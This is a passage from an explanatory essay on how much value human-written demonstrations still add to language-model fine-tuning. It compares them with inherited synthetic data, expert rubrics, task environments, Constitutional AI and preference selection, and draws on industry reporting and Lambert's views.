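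### Demonstrations that a model inherits

A developer that buys no demonstrations can still benefit from those that others bought. Llama 2-Chat was trained on 27,540 demonstrations and then generated the answers for Llama 3's first round of training. GPT-4o generated many of the answers used to train Tülu 3. It was presumably trained on human answers too, since its developer, OpenAI, had hired labelers for InstructGPT.

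Some of this inheritance comes through pretraining. DeepSeek found that web pages in its pretraining data included answers by OpenAI's models. People also post their conversations with chatbots online, and collections such as ShareGPT and WildChat contain many thousands of them. A recent pretrained model may therefore have been trained on many examples of assistant responses before SFT begins. GPT-3 was pretrained too early for that, so it had more to learn from InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations.

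The size of the new SFT set is then a poor guide to what the next demonstration will add. On the illustrative curve used earlier, going from 1,000 to 2,000 demonstrations raised the score by 2.8 points. If the model has already inherited the equivalent of 20,000, the same additional thousand raises it by only

$$
\frac{300}{\sqrt{20{,}000}}-\frac{300}{\sqrt{21{,}000}}\approx 0.05 \text{ points.}
$$

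Inheritance therefore helps explain why another demonstration is worth little to a developer today. But we can't conclude from that developer's choices that the first few thousand demonstrations are unimportant, since it may be relying on someone else's. Lambert describes a similar division of labor in *Lecture 7*, where human data helps set the frontier and start progress, and developers then scale it up with synthetic data.

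Demonstrations may also be worth more to the field than to the company that pays for them. If a company buys 10,000 answers and trains a public model on them, competitors can collect that model's outputs and train on those. The company bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to buy fewer than would be best for everyone. Lambert notes that closed developers stopped providing their models' full reasoning through their APIs, which makes this copying harder.

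Inheritance can even affect the answers that a developer buys from people. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI, which a spokeswoman said some had been caught doing. If a contractor pastes in a chatbot's answer, the developer pays $111 an hour for text it could have bought for about a cent. An experiment on such answers would underestimate the value of human writing.

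### What developers buy from experts

Meta didn't test the professional knowledge of the people who wrote Llama 2's demonstrations, so its choice is weak evidence about answers from leading specialists. Developers have since begun to hire specialists on a large scale. *Feeding the machine*, which The Verge published in December 2025, reports that AI developers spent more than $10 billion on training data that year, based on rough estimates from investors and industry insiders.

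The market has kept growing. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake's annualized revenue from AI training reached nearly $1 billion, up from at most $10 million a year earlier. In November 2026, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

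According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. At its average rate of $111 an hour, that is about 36,000 hours of work a day, more than the roughly 20,000 hours of human feedback that InstructGPT took in total.

Most accounts of this work describe people judging answers rather than writing them. Hornstein and Weinberg describe lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs who grade models' answers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* lists the tasks as writing complex prompts, evaluating reasoning and grading outputs. The Verge describes heavy demand for rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. OpenAI published one for a medical benchmark that covers answers to a user asking about an unresponsive neighbor. The model gets credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform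 CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria.

Developers also buy task environments, simplified copies of software in which a model can practice jobs such as sending an email or updating a customer's record. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter post for the research institute Epoch AI, call these environments central to how leading developers train models. They cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. The news site ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments together in 2025, and $8 billion by 2030.

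People who write rubrics told The Verge that one often takes ten hours or more. At $111 an hour, ten hours cost $1,110, as much as five specialist answers in the budget above. The model can only copy an answer, but a rubric can be used to score every attempt the model makes, including attempts that are better than the expert's own. People in the data industry say that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a training run. Developers presumably expect each rubric to be worth more than five answers, though this is another inference from what they buy, with the same weaknesses.

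### How much of this is demonstration?

Experts still write some answers. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's experts write medical cases, legal questions and mathematics problems that are hard enough to make the model fail, and then correct its answer. The correction is an edit or a demonstration, depending on how much of the model's answer they keep. Surge AI, another large data company, offers data for "mimicking a master" alongside human feedback, rubrics and environments. Its founder, Edwin Chen, told The Verge that the newer kinds of data are "almost complementary" to the older ones, which developers still buy.

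Experts can also demonstrate how they work without writing a model answer. In *Researchers Record Their Work So AI Can Do Their Jobs*, Drew describes AI researchers recording their work. Such recordings could include the failed attempts and checks that DeepSeek found missing from people's written solutions.

Developers don't publish how much they spend on each kind of data, and the market's total size tells us little about demonstrations. Even a tiny share could pay for a great many. If 1 percent of the $10 billion went to specialist answers at $222 each, it would buy

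$$
\frac{\$100\ \text{million}}{\$222}\approx 450{,}000 \text{ answers,}
$$

or about 16 times as many as Meta collected for Llama 2. (The data companies' own margins would lower that number.) Human demonstrations could make up a falling share of training data while developers buy more of them than ever.

Some expert answers may not appear in any count of demonstrations. Lambert reproduces a prompt in which a model is given a science question and an ideal reference answer and told to write a rubric for the question. If an expert wrote that answer, it influences what the model being trained is rewarded for, but that model is never trained to reproduce it token by token.

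Expert answers can also lose their value quickly. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, trains models for Surge AI. Dagens PS reports that he designs problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, and then the latest ChatGPT answers them within half an hour. If the model can already produce a correct solution, training it on his solution will improve it little. The developer would have to find problems that a person can solve but the model still can't, and these are getting rarer in some fields.

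The conclusion that extra demonstrations are worth little therefore applies best to generalists' answers to ordinary requests. Developers' spending on experts shows that they value human expertise, but it doesn't show how much they would gain from one more expert demonstration. Foody told the magazine Fast Company that demand for experts was three to four times what Mercor could supply. He sells their work, so that estimate needs independent support.

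### What a benchmark might overlook

Developers usually decide what data is worth by testing the models they train on it, so they will miss any benefit the tests don't measure.

Developers often use language models to compare assistants, and Lambert cites research showing that models rate their own answers higher than those of other models. Suppose a developer trains one assistant on people's answers and another on GPT-4o's, then uses GPT-4o to judge which is better. The second assistant may win because it has learned to write like GPT-4o. Human demonstrations would then look less valuable than they are.

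Most tests also don't measure how many different good answers a model can give. Suppose ten labelers are asked whether to lend money to a friend, and six advise against it while four advise a small loan. After SFT on all ten answers, the model should give each kind of advice about as often as the labelers did. If the developer trains instead on a teacher's most probable answer, the model will learn only one kind. A test that accepts either kind of advice would give the two models the same score.

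Repeated training on models' own outputs can make this worse, an effect called model collapse. Rare facts and styles disappear first, and small errors build up. Lambert calls this worry outdated in *Lecture 7*, because developers can avoid collapse by removing duplicates, filtering carefully, using several teachers and mixing in human data. However, the human data doesn't have to be new demonstrations.

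Hired writers may not add much variety either. OpenAI chose labelers who agreed with its researchers, and Meta tested whether candidates agreed with its guidelines. Answers from 40 people trained to follow one set of instructions could be less varied than answers from several different models. A direct test would train one model on the human answers and another on the model-written answers, then compare the range and average quality of the two models' answers.

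Lambert notes that nobody has studied whether human data gives developers finer control over products or a model's personality. The possibility of such benefits is a good reason not to conclude that extra demonstrations have almost no value, but it isn't evidence that they have much.

### What imitation can teach about conduct

An assistant also has to decide how frank to be with a grieving user, and when a request is too dangerous to help with. No program can check these decisions, and people disagree about them. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at Cohere, told The Verge that reinforcement learning needs a single reward function and is not very good at handling several conflicting values.

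A model trained to imitate another model's answers can pick up that model's way of responding, including its bad habits. Training a model on a random sample of its own answers teaches it nothing new. But a model may answer differently when given instructions, and training it on those answers can make it behave that way without the instructions.

In Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, people write a set of principles called a constitution. The model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer in light of one of the principles and revises it, often several times. The developer then trains the model on the original prompt and the final answer, without the principles. Treating the whole process as one step, let $p(y\mid x,c)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ after it has seen principle $c$. As in Llama 3's self-training, SFT pushes the new model to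 copy the probabilities that produced the answers, but here those are $p(y\mid x,c)$ and the new model sees only $x$. The new model therefore learns to answer as the old one did with the principle, without having to see it. The new information comes from the human-written principle, not from a human demonstration.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used a similar idea to train its Composer 2.5 model. A judge model checked Composer's attempts for common bugs and inserted a hint where it found one. Cursor then trained Composer toward what it would have written with the hint, so that it could learn to avoid the bug without the hint.

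Both methods rely on the model's understanding of the principle or hint. If it takes "be honest" to mean "be blunt," it will write blunt revisions and learn from them. A person who writes a kind but honest answer can show what the principle means in a case the model gets wrong. That demonstration could be valuable even if the model generally writes well. This may be one reason annotators wrote safety responses for Llama 3.

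### What selection by people adds

Comparisons can change a model's conduct without anyone writing an answer. Suppose a share $g$ of a model's answers to medical questions admit uncertainty where they should. A judge sees two answers at a time. If only one of them admits uncertainty, the judge chooses it with probability $r$. If the developer trains the model on the chosen answers, the new share is

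$$
g' = g^2 + 2g(1-g)\,r
$$

The first term covers pairs in which both answers admit uncertainty, and the second covers pairs in which only one does.

| How often the judge prefers the answer that admits uncertainty | Start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 20% | 26% | 34% | 43% |
| 50 percent | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 percent | 20% | 14% | 9% | 6% |

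Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while models' preferences have little noise but more bias. Noise moves $r$ toward 50 percent and slows the improvement. A bias toward confident answers can push $r$ below 50 percent, which makes the model worse every round. Human judges are valuable if they prefer the better answer on average, even if they often make mistakes. But they can also share a bias, as when Llama 2's raters preferred an answer for its style.

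Selection works slowly if the model rarely behaves in the desired way. If only one answer in a thousand admits uncertainty, even a perfect judge can at most double that share in each round of two-way comparisons. A few demonstrations could be worth a great deal at that point. Once the behavior is common, the developer may get more from comparisons than from more demonstrations.

### The developers that disclose least

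The claim that developers cut back on human-written demonstrations comes mostly from developers that publish their methods. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor places tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Outsiders can't tell how many demonstrations these experts write, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have increased their use of them while open developers reduced theirs.

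The open developers may also be unrepresentative. Ai2 could train Tülu 3 on answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model. A company that already has the strongest model in a field can't do this, so demonstrations from human experts should be worth more to it. The developers that disclose the least may therefore benefit most from another demonstration.

Llama 3 is some evidence against this objection, because Meta relied mainly on model-written answers even though it had no stronger model to teach the 405B version. But that was a single model in 2024, and Meta's annotators still edited answers where the model did badly.

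Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, suggested to The Verge that some of the secrecy comes from what AI companies tell investors. They say their models will soon generalize to new tasks, and heavy spending on data for each separate task weakens that case. This is speculation, but it would explain why companies talk more about data centers than about the people they hire.

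### Lambert's view and its critics

Lambert thinks synthetic data has "largely won" in SFT, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. He considers the evidence on preference data mixed. Some of the later research he cites supports using both human and synthetic preference data, with people judging the difficult cases and models judging the rest.

Kang is more optimistic about human data in general. He says AI companies are spending more on it than ever, and argues that their need for it would fall as models improved if they were right about generalization. He attributes the improvements to data made for particular uses, and predicts that high-quality human data in each field will be the main bottleneck for progress. That doesn't contradict Lambert's view of SFT, because experts could supply the data as rubrics, environments and judgments.

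Ashok and May offer a more direct challenge, since their models got noticeably worse when the last human examples were removed from the training data. But GPT-3.5 wrote their synthetic examples, and Lambert thinks models of that generation weren't yet reliable enough to write training data. He says the same of Llama 2, even though Scialom's team trusted it to write Llama 3's first answers. So Lambert and Scialom seem to disagree about when models became better than human writers, and the date probably differs by task.

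Lambert and Kang come closest to agreeing about the problems that current models still fail. Lambert allows that human-written answers may still be useful for these problems, which are the ones Mercor's experts write and correct.
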